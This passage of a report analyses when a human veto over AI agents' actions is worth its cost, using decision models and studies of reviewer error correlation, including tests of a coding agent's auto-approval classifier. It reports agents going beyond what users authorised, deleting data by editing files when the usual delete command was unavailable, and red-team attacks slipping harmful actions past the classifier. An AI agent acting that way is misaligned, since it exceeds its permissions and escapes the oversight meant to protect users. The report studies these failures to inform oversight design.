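Even a moderate bias could make a weak veto a net loss. If the earlier reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 counted every harm twice at R = 20, they would choose the cut-off that is best for R = 40. They would catch 34% of harmful actions but block 8% of good ones, turning a gain of about 95B into a loss of about 106B.

Still, some extra weight on harm done may be justified. Many people, including many moral philosophers, believe that the duty not to injure someone is stronger than the duty to help them. If a company's AI sends a customer's savings to a stranger, the company has wronged that customer in a way it wouldn't if the AI failed to find them a better interest rate. Someone who holds this view can multiply C by a weight. In the running example, a weight of 2 lowers the break-even R from 16.5 to 8.25, so the veto would be worth keeping at R = 10.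 It is better to set this weight openly as a policy than to leave it to each reviewer, who might unknowingly apply it a second time.

The argument for a weight is weaker when the same people bear both kinds of error. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, people have good reason to want the drug policy that gives them the lowest total risk. The argument is also weaker when the blocked action would have stopped harm that the organisation was already causing. If a company is leaking customers' data through a security hole and refuses an AI's proposal to close it, the company goes on harming those customers.

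## What changes when harm cannot be undone?

If an action is irreversible and its effects will soon be clearer, waiting may be better than acting now, even when acting now has a positive expected value. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea into environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes its simplest version. In each of two periods, an owner can preserve a piece of land or develop it. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how valuable each use will be. Development is permanent, so the owner can act on that information only if the land was preserved in the first period. Fisher admits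 that analysts, himself included, had long replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average, which leaves out this advantage of preserving the land first.

Suppose an AI that manages a fishery proposes to stock a lake with a new species that nobody could remove afterwards. The fish would bring in 10 this year. Next year, there would be a 70% chance that they bring in another 40 and a 30% chance that they wipe out the native stock, at a loss of 100. Researchers are already testing the species in another lake and will know by next year which would happen.

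| Decision | This year | Next year, good news (70%) | Next year, bad news (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the fish now | +10 | +40 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait for the test, then decide | 0 | +40 | 0 | 28 |

A human who refused the proposal this year would add 20, even if they knew nothing about fish, as long as the AI could propose it again after the test. Unlike in the earlier calculations, refusing at random helps here even though the proposal gains 8 on average.

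But this is a better argument for waiting than for human judgment. Suppose the AI makes 100 such proposals, of which 30 would turn out badly. Acting on them all immediately gains 800. If a human refuses 30% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, and the refused good ones go ahead a year later, the total rises to 1,575. Making every proposal wait for its test gains 2,800 without a reviewer. An AI that took option value into account would wait anyway, so a veto adds this kind of value only when the AI is too quick to act.

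Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn enough from it. If the test gave the right answer 80% of the time, whether the species was safe or not, waiting would be worth 16.4, still more than 8. Below about 66%, releasing the fish now would be better. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise says that this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

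### Why the size of the good news doesn't matter

In a 1994 book, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm may do better to wait even if the factory would make a profit on average.

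Fisher argues that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is formally equivalent to the environmental one. In both, waiting is worth something only to people who will learn by waiting and can still choose afterwards. But the two values can differ. In the fish example, the test is worth 28 to a manager who has already decided to wait, because without it they would never release the fish (a release next year would lose 2 on average). The ability to postpone is worth only 20, because the manager could get 8 by acting now. The cancellation of terms in Fisher's proof is valid only if the manager would have waited even without expecting to learn anything. For a veto, 20 is the relevant figure, because the alternative to refusing is acting now.

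*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Investors should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that committing is a mistake times the average size of that mistake. In the fish example, waiting loses 10, while committing carries a 30% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 30. Waiting is therefore better by 20.

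The gain from a successful release doesn't appear in this rule. If the fish might bring in 400 next year instead of 40, releasing them now would be worth 260 and waiting 280, so waiting would still be better by 20. Bernanke later named this the "bad news principle". Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that investors collect the rewards of good news whether they commit now or wait, so those rewards don't affect which is better. A larger possible benefit is therefore no reason to hurry an irreversible action, unless delay would put the benefit at risk.

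Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will soon lessen. Bernanke pictures an investor's experience as an urn, to which the investor adds a white marble after each good result and a black one after each bad result. The fuller the urn, the less one more marble changes the proportions. In his model, investors with fuller urns are more willing to commit. An organisation similarly has more reason to hold back the irreversible actions of a newly installed AI than those of an AI with a long record, because it will learn more from the new AI's next hundred results.

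### When refusing is the irreversible choice

Refusing can also close off an option, but the bad news principle assumes the opportunity will still be there after the wait. Suppose another company might buy the fishing rights before the test is finished. If the fish might bring in 40, acting now is better only if the chance of losing the rights is above 71%. If they might bring in 400, a chance of just over 7% is enough.

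The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when someone buys equipment that has only one use. A manager might refuse an AI's plan and buy such equipment instead. If the plan then proved safe, the manager couldn't get the money back.

The advice also reverses when people can stop an action in time. If the fishery could remove the new species after bad news, at no cost and before it did any damage, releasing the fish now would be worth 38. Waiting would still be worth 28, so a refusal would lose 10. Waiting would be better only if removal cost more than about 33. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly finds that uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of a reversible business investment.

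Sometimes people can learn only by acting. If nobody were testing the species elsewhere, refusing the proposal would mean that people knew no more next year than they do now, and the fishery would miss an average gain of 8. A smaller release might be best. If the fishery put a tenth of the fish in an enclosed part of the lake, and this revealed as much as a full release, the plan would be worth 26. A veto that lets the AI propose a smaller version could therefore be much better than one that only blocks.

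Even when waiting brings information, the prospect of learning more favours keeping options open only for some decisions. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that for all-or-nothing decisions, if waiting is best when people expect to learn a little, it is also best when they expect to learn more. He gets a similar result for a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back again. The more the planner expects to learn before the next decision, the less land they should pave now.

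But Epstein also describes someone who divides their wealth between three periods and doesn't yet know what return their later savings will earn. They can't recover money they spend now. Expecting to learn more about the return gives them a reason to save more, so that they have more to invest wisely, but also a reason to save less, because better decisions later will make their savings go further. In Epstein's model, they save less if doubling their spending would more than halve the value they get from an extra dollar. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

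A human who approves or refuses a single proposal makes an all-or-nothing decision, so Epstein's exception doesn't apply. The exception could matter when an AI proposes how much of something to use up, such as the water in a reservoir. In that case, expecting better forecasts next month isn't always a good reason to release less water today.

### Harm that ends everything

Some harms also destroy every opportunity that would have come later. A mistake might bankrupt a company, for example, or kill the person an AI was supposed to help. The following model of such harms is original to this report.

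In each period, the AI approves one action. With probability h the action is fatal and everything ends, and otherwise it gains B. A discount factor, δ, gives the present value of a gain that arrives one period later, so at δ = 0.999 a gain next period is worth 99.9% as much as the same gain now. If the AI acts alone, the value of the whole future, V, satisfies

V = (1 − h)(B + δV), so V = (1 − h)B/(1 − δ + δh).

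With a veto, the organisation gains B only if the action is good and the human approves it. The future continues unless the action is fatal and the human misses it. The value with the veto, W, therefore satisfies

Solving W = (1 − h)(1 − f)B + δ(1 − h(1 − c))W for W gives W = (1 − h)(1 − f)B/(1 − δ + δh(1 − c)).

Reviews are free in this model, and a refused action gains nothing. Setting W greater than V and simplifying shows that the veto pays when

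c/f > 1 + (1 − δ)/(δh).

This is the static break-even rule with the loss C set to δV, the discounted value of everything the AI would have done afterward. The table shows the required veto ratio when one approval in 10,000 is fatal, and the results for the human from the running example.

| Discount factor | Veto ratio needed | Value with the AI alone | Value with the human veto |
|---|---|---|---|
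| 0.99 | 102 | 99B | 94B |
| 0.999 | 11 | 909B | 888B |
| 0.9999 | 2 | 5,000B | 5,588B |
| 1 | just over 1 | 9,999B | 13,570B |

This human's veto ratio is 6, so the veto is worthwhile only when δ is above about 0.9995. At a lower δ, the future counts for too little to justify blocking so many present gains.

With no discounting, any veto better than chance is worth having. The AI acting alone would complete an average of 9,999 good actions before the fatal one. If a human refused 5% of actions at random, those 9,999 would take longer, but the average would stay the same. A human who is more likely to refuse fatal actions than good ones raises the average, in this case to 13,570.

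This result does not depend on the harmful share. In the static calculations, if an AI made a tenth as many harmful mistakes, the human's veto ratio had to be ten times higher for the veto to be worthwhile. With ruin and no discounting, an AI that is ten times safer also has ten times as long a future to lose, so the lower chance of harm and the larger loss cancel out. If people discount the future at all, a weak veto is still not worthwhile when the AI is safe enough.

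The rule is easier to use with yearly figures. When the AI acts often and the risks are small, the required veto ratio is about the yearly discount rate divided by the yearly chance of ruin, plus 1. A company that discounts by 4% a year, and whose AI has a 1% chance of ruining it each year, needs a human with a veto ratio above 5. If the chance of ruin is 0.1%, the ratio must be above 41. The discount rate should include the chance that something else will end the company first, since a future that is less likely to arrive is worth less effort to protect.

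A fatal action would cost most organisations more than the AI's own contribution. Suppose a company also earns 5B per period from the rest of its business, which the action would end. At δ = 0.999, the required veto ratio then falls from 11 to about 1.8. If the company earns more than about 10B per period from that business, it would do better never to use the AI than to let it act alone. With the human from the running example, this limit rises to about 13.6B, so between the two limits the AI is worth using only with the veto.

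A veto reduces the risk from each action but doesn't remove it, and small risks add up. If one approval in 10,000 is fatal, an organisation that lets the AI act alone has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 approvals. The human from the running example raises this to 50%. After 50,000 approvals, the chances are 0.7% and 3%. Even a human who caught 90% of fatal actions would leave only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 approvals. To survive indefinitely, the organisation must keep reducing the risk. For example, if the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2%.

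The catch rate in this model covers only fatal actions, and an organisation can't learn it from its own history because it wouldn't have survived a miss. Managers could test the human on staged examples or study organisations that failed, but people who notice ordinary mistakes may not notice an unfamiliar disaster.

### How much precaution is enough?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make a strong case for refusing when ruin is possible. They argue that if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. An AI's approval and a human reviewer's lack of objections would both fall well short of this standard.

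They limit the principle to actions that risk total ruin. For other harms, they recommend ordinary risk management, and they warn against using the principle to justify every cautious act. They treat ruin differently because statistics can mislead when the worst outcomes haven't had time to appear, and because a society can't learn from its own destruction the way a company can learn from small failures. *Precautionary Principle*, a summary from the New England Complex Systems Institute, where two of the paper's authors work, adds that people who keep taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined.

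The ruin model supports much of this. Suppose everything else a society produces in each period is worth a million times the gain from one AI action, and δ is 0.999. The action is then worth taking only if its chance of destroying everything is below about one in a billion. This is close to requiring near-certainty that the action is safe, and it follows from an ordinary expected-value calculation with a finite loss.

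It also shows that a weak veto can do little against such risks. If one in 100 million of the AI's approvals would be fatal, the risk is ten times the limit of one in a billion. The human from the running example would reduce it by only about a quarter. A human who refused 5% of good actions would have to catch more than 90% of fatal ones to bring the risk down to the limit. If the human can't do that, the society should refuse all such actions, even if the veto looks much better than no veto.

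NECSI goes further and treats ruin as an infinite loss, so that no benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. An infinite loss multiplied by a chance of one in a trillion is still infinite, so the principle would forbid almost any action that anyone could connect to a disaster. It would also forbid refusing the action if refusing carried its own small chance of disaster, which makes the principle impossible to apply when every option carries some risk. The best anyone could do then would be to choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin, whatever its other consequences.

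The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (2005). He argues that people can't be precautionary in general, because there are risks on all sides. They tend to guard against the risks that come to mind easily, even when others are larger. For example, someone reviewing an AI's proposal to shut down a power station's cooling pump might easily imagine the damage from the shutdown and overlook the damage from leaving a faulty pump running.

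A weak veto could even make ruin more likely. In the running example, with one fatal action in 10,000, the human stops 3 fatal actions in every 100,000 actions but also blocks about 5,000 good ones. If more than about 0.06% of those blocked good actions were essential to the organisation's survival, as some urgent repairs might be, the veto would cause more ruin than it prevented. An organisation applying a precautionary rule therefore has to consider which refusals would be dangerous, as well as which approvals.

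Sunstein still supports some precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. When regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe.

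If a precaution is valued for keeping an option open, there is a limit to what is worth giving up for it. In the fish example, the manager should give up no more than 20 to keep the choice open until the test is finished. A precaution that required giving up 25 would not be worth taking, even though the harm it prevented was permanent.

The word "irreversible" is also too broad to decide much without an estimate of how large the loss is. Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves in only one direction. A wasted afternoon cannot be recovered, but few people would require a second approval to prevent one. The loss of option value depends on how much the action narrows later choices.

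Organisations also need to limit the losses they put into the calculation. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and a reviewer puts the loss at a billion times B, the expected loss is 1,000B and refusing looks obviously right. A reviewer who wanted to refuse something safer could choose a larger number. But a company that gains B per period and has a δ of 0.9999 has at most about 10,000B of its own future to lose, even if nothing else would ever have gone wrong. With that limit, the expected loss is 0.01B and the action should go ahead.

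The limit has to cover losses to everyone, since a company can do more damage to other people than the company itself is worth. People may disagree about the size of that damage, but they can at least say what would be destroyed and how long it would have lasted. If they agree that the total loss could be at most 10,000B, they only need to decide whether the probability of disaster is above or below one in 10,000.

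## Do people catch the errors that an AI lets through?

The calculations so far used assumed catch rates. A measured rate has to come from harmful actions that the AI has already approved, and people usually catch a smaller share of those than of harmful actions in general. The AI has already blocked the ones that are easiest to recognise, and some of the rest would mislead almost anyone. If a fraudster's invoice copies a real supplier's layout and reference numbers, the AI and the human may both approve it.

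How much this matters depends on the covariance of the two reviewers' mistakes, which measures how much more often they miss the same harmful action than chance would predict. If the AI misses a fraction m₁ of harmful actions and the human misses a fraction m₂, then

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + covariance.

Dividing by m₁ gives the human's miss rate on the actions that the AI approved. The catch rate that matters for a veto is therefore

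c = (1 − m₂) − covariance/m₁.

Suppose an AI approves 100 of 1,000 harmful candidates, and a human would approve 700 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 70, and the human stops 30 of the AI's 100 mistakes, as in the running example. If their mistakes have a covariance of 0.02, both approve 90, and the human stops only 10. With f still at 5%, the break-even R rises from 16.5 to 49.5.

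The correlation between their mistakes in that case is low, at about 0.15. But when the AI misses 10% of harmful actions and the human misses 70%, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.22, and at that level the human catches nothing that the AI missed. A low correlation is therefore not enough to show that a veto adds much.

The covariance can also be negative, which means the human is best at spotting the mistakes the AI overlooks. At −0.02, the human would stop 50 of the AI's 100 mistakes. It also helps if the human and the AI mistakenly refuse some of the same good actions, because the human's veto then blocks fewer additional ones.

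### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from AI models judging the same material. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a maths solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception.

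Li and Hai estimated latent correlations, which compare the strength of the evidence behind two models' votes instead of the votes themselves. Between openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones. When the same model voted twice, the median correlation was 1, so the second vote added almost no information.

They also prove that requiring unanimous approval protects less when reviewers' mistakes are correlated. Suppose half of all bad projects fool a reviewer 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A single reviewer approves 30% of bad projects. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would approve 9%. Instead, both approve 25% of the more convincing half and 1% of the rest, which averages 13%. The extra four percentage points are the covariance. Correlation raises the approval rate for any group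 of two or more reviewers, as long as some bad projects are more convincing than others.

Correlated mistakes reduce the benefit of a second reviewer in the example from Sah and Stiglitz's model, where each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. With independent mistakes, requiring two approvals raised the total value from 50 to 55. If the latent correlation is 0.6 for both kinds of project, two reviewers both approve about 17% of the bad projects instead of 9%, and about 70% of the good ones instead of 64%. The total is then about 52.6, so the second reviewer adds roughly half as much value as with independent mistakes.

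Larger panels have the same problem. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.39, which made nine AI judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on almost none. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

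Still, in Li and Hai's tests, choosing the number of approvals according to how bad each kind of error is helped more than allowing for correlated errors. Using this rule instead of a majority vote cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also allowing for correlated errors cut it to 50.77. An organisation that hasn't yet estimated how much worse one kind of error is than the other should probably do that first.

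### How far human mistakes overlap with an AI's

People seem to share many mistakes with AI models, though fewer than AI models share with each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave people and AI models 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out a task or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. For the human answer, they used the most common response from three people working without AI help. The correlation between human and AI mistakes was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

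The human groups answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right only 36.7% of the time. Someone who relied on the groups' overall accuracy would therefore greatly overestimate how often they could correct the AI.

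Even 36.7% may be too high, because the researchers chose tasks on which AI models did fairly badly. They excluded several tests of monitoring AI systems because models already scored about 95%. On tasks like those, few mistakes remain for people to correct, and those few could be unusually hard.

The household-robot tasks are the closest to a veto. Of the tasks Sonnet accepted in one group, people refused 48 unsafe ones and 15 safe ones. A human veto over Sonnet would have been worthwhile there even if an unsafe task did only a third as much harm as a safe one did good. Unsafe tasks would be much rarer in a real home, though. If they were 100 times rarer relative to safe ones, the break-even R would be about 31. The veto would have helped less with Gemini, stopping 20 unsafe tasks and blocking 14 safe ones.

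AI assistance made people less likely to correct an AI's mistakes. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them, accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose on the questions the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An organisation that tested only overall accuracy could easily mistake more agreement with the AI for better oversight. It isn't known whether people were randomly assigned to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

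Other studies also find that human and AI errors partly overlap. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models tried to recognise fake images presented as legal evidence. The correlation between a person's and a model's correct answers was between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors were positively correlated. The researchers tried to make the AI err differently by prompting it to look for human errors, argue against the human view or use other information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 trials.

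No single correlation between doctors' errors and an AI's will apply everywhere. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the overlap depends on the task, the mix of patients, the version of the model and how people use it. It recommends that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before adopting an AI.

Human reviewers may add most by noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. About 25% of human comments concerned missing information, compared with 5% of AI comments, which were more often about formatting. When a human and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the human raised a concern that the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases. That figure leaves out problems that neither noticed, so it isn't a catch rate. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes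 and the whole project, raised only 1% to 4% of 1,912 concerns that experts had confirmed.

People can notice different errors than an AI does and still miss most of the ones it lets through. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models checking clinical notes were especially poor at spotting omissions. It compares them with doctors in an earlier study who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the false statements. That is close to the 30% in the running example, but it covers all the planted errors, not just the ones an AI checker would have let through.

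### A test with 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic published the figures needed for this calculation in August 2026, when it changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, gets approval to run commands. Previously, the user usually had to approve a command before it ran. In the new default, "auto mode", a second AI model, the classifier, reviews commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

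Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers refused 143 of the commands and the classifier refused 937. The classifier alone refused 800, and the testers alone refused six. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

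| | Classifier refused | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the classifier alone.

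The correlation between the testers' and the classifier's mistakes was 0.09, yet it cut the useful catch rate by more than half. If the evidence was normally distributed, the latent correlation was about 0.28, less than half of what Li and Hai found between AI models. A human can therefore add little even when they share far fewer blind spots with an AI than another AI would.

### What the testers' veto would be worth

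The study doesn't report how often testers refused good commands. As a rough substitute, the table sets f in both columns to 3%, the share of permission requests that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. It also assumes that 1% of the actions under review are harmful.

| | All dangerous commands | Commands the classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Veto ratio | 4.5 | 1.7 |
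| Band of R where the veto is the best policy | 22 to 111 | 57 to 101 |
| Width of the band | 5.1 | 1.8 |

On the commands that the classifier allowed, the veto is the best of the three policies only for people whose cost ratios fall in a band where the highest ratio is 1.8 times the lowest. In the running example, the highest is about eight times the lowest.

The classifier also makes harmful actions rarer among those the human reviews, but the table keeps the harmful share at 1%. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. If a human reviews them all without the classifier, the veto stops about 14 harmful actions and blocks 297 good ones, so it breaks even at R = 22. The classifier would let through about 11 of the harmful actions. It would also let through about 9,860 of the good ones, since Anthropic found in an earlier test on its own employees' work that the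 classifier blocked 0.4% of good actions. A human who then reviewed the classifier's approvals would stop about 0.6 harmful actions and still block nearly 300 good ones, which raises the break-even R to about 520. If the human's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, it would be about 200.

Once the classifier has allowed a command, a tester's approval is also very weak evidence of safety, lowering the odds that the command is harmful by only about 2%. Managers may treat it as much stronger evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which people treat agreement between two sources as independent confirmation, so they count the shared evidence twice and become too confident.

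A stricter classifier would probably be a better second check. Auto mode's fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and its slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of good ones. The two stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. Blocking everything the first stage flags would therefore stop about 61% of the harmful actions that the full system lets through, and block about 8% of the good ones. That is a veto ratio of about 7.5, compared with about 1.7 for the testers. But the test included only 52 harmful actions, so the miss rates are imprecise. Those actions were real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and they may have been harder to judge than the testers' commands.

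The human's veto ratio is even less certain. Six refusals out of 116 are consistent with a true catch rate from about 2% to 11%. With f at 3%, the ratio could be below 1, which is worse than refusing at random, or as high as about 3.6. The value of f is also a guess, and 3% may be too high. Some of the 3% of requests that users refuse must be harmful, and the classifier would already have blocked some of the good actions that people wrongly refuse. If f were 1%, the observed catch rate would give a ratio of about 5.

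### Testers, users and ordinary work

Anthropic makes the classifier and had a commercial reason to show that it works, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files or customers to lose. This may have made them less careful than real users, although knowing that they were in a study could have made them more careful. The test may also have favoured the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task could be easier for software to recognise than a mistake that an agent makes while trying to help.

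The calculation also combines figures from different groups of people. The catch rate comes from paid testers, the 3% refusal rate from Claude Code users and the classifier's 0.4% from Anthropic's employees. If real users refuse fewer good actions than the testers did, the calculation makes the testers' veto look more selective than it was. The testers were not reviewing commands after the classifier had approved them. People who knew that an AI had already checked a command might look at it less carefully.

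The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% to about 5% over long sessions, while the classifier's stayed the same. At f = 3%, a catch rate of 5% gives a veto ratio of only about 1.7, even when no classifier screens the commands first. If the testers' catch rate on commands that the classifier allowed fell in the same proportion, it would drop below 3% late in a session, and the veto would be worse than random. The section after next discusses how a veto affects people's attention.

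Outside the study, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people don't approve everything by habit. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they would catch more harmful plans.

Many users avoid having to approve each action individually. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active users of the command-line version had created rules approving some commands in advance. The human veto therefore covered fewer actions than it would have if every action had required approval.

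Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is in the same direction as the experiment's. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

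### Independent tests of the classifier

The classifier's 89% catch rate doesn't hold for less obvious mistakes. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made clear what the user wanted but left open which files or systems the agent could touch, or how much damage it might do. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

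Part of the reason was that the classifier never saw 37% of the actions. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without review, because version control, which keeps earlier copies, usually makes such edits easy to inspect and undo. When the agents couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, they often got the same result by editing a file. A person who approved each edit would have had a chance to notice. People might also catch a larger share of the errors in these edits than in commands the classifier has approved, because no AI check has already removed the errors that are easy to spot.

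Auto mode also did badly on the 160 actions that the classifier did review. It missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Its catch rate of 29.7% was slightly lower than its false-veto rate, so on these tasks it was no better than refusing at random. Ji and colleagues emphasize that this was a stress test and doesn't contradict Anthropic's better results on other work. They tested the system in April 2026, before the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

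Some of those improvements followed tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tried to get harmful actions past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The share of the classifier's misses that a human reviewer catches might therefore change with each new version.

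Neither auto mode nor a person is likely to stop a command whose harm doesn't appear in its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed such a command while the agent was doing exactly what the user had asked. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, and the tool also replaced the program's source code with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables.

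The researchers first ran each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it could do no damage, and gave an AI reviewer a short report of what had changed. The report on the first command showed the missing source code, and the report on the second showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. With these reports, the reviewer blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. A person could use the same kind of report. If neither the AI nor the human can see a danger, new information may help more than asking the human to be more suspicious.

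Automatic review is spreading before anyone has settled these questions. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make automatic review the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers acknowledge that the classifier may be worse than a user who carefully checks every action.

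AI companies also use automatic monitors for their own research. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity there reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, and nobody has published a comparable test of how well those reviewers do. The monitors have flagged much of what these reviewers see. To measure how well reviewers catch what the monitors miss, a company would have to show them activity that the monitors had passed, including some that it already knew was harmful.

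## Do human refusals help in courts, child protection and hiring?

Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers missed because it had planted them. In courts, child-protection offices and companies, people overrule algorithms in real cases, and researchers can later check who was arrested or who stayed in a job. Most studies of these decisions date from before 2025 and involve simple scoring tools, so their numbers may not carry over to current AI systems, but they show how people use a veto when the consequences are real.

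### What nobody sees after a refusal

A refused action has no outcome to observe. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can see whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the running example, the organisation would see 70 harmful actions among the 9,475 that went ahead, but it wouldn't know how many of the 525 refused actions would have been harmful. It could tell only that the human's catch rate was somewhere between zero and 88%.

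If the possible harm is small, the organisation can let a random sample of refused actions go ahead. At R = 20, allowing 50 of the 525 refused actions would lose about 10B on average. But only about three of the 50 would be harmful, too few for a precise estimate.

Another method is to assign actions at random to reviewers who differ in strictness. Suppose one reviewer refuses nothing, and 100 of their 10,000 actions turn out harmful. A second reviewer refuses 525 of another 10,000, and 70 of the rest turn out harmful. The second reviewer probably stopped about 30 harmful actions, even though nobody saw what the refused ones would have done. Chance could easily move that difference by 13 either way, so a real comparison would need several times as many actions.

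### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied the second method to 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, an algorithm recommended release or detention before trial, and a judge made the final decision. By law, judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again. The table shows what happened to the defendants. Those counted as detained include people who couldn't pay the bail the judge set.

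| Algorithm's recommendation | Released | Detained | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

If release is the action, judges vetoed it only in the 3,784 cases where they detained someone the algorithm recommended releasing. In the 3,142 cases where they released someone the algorithm would have detained, they took an action that the algorithm had recommended against.

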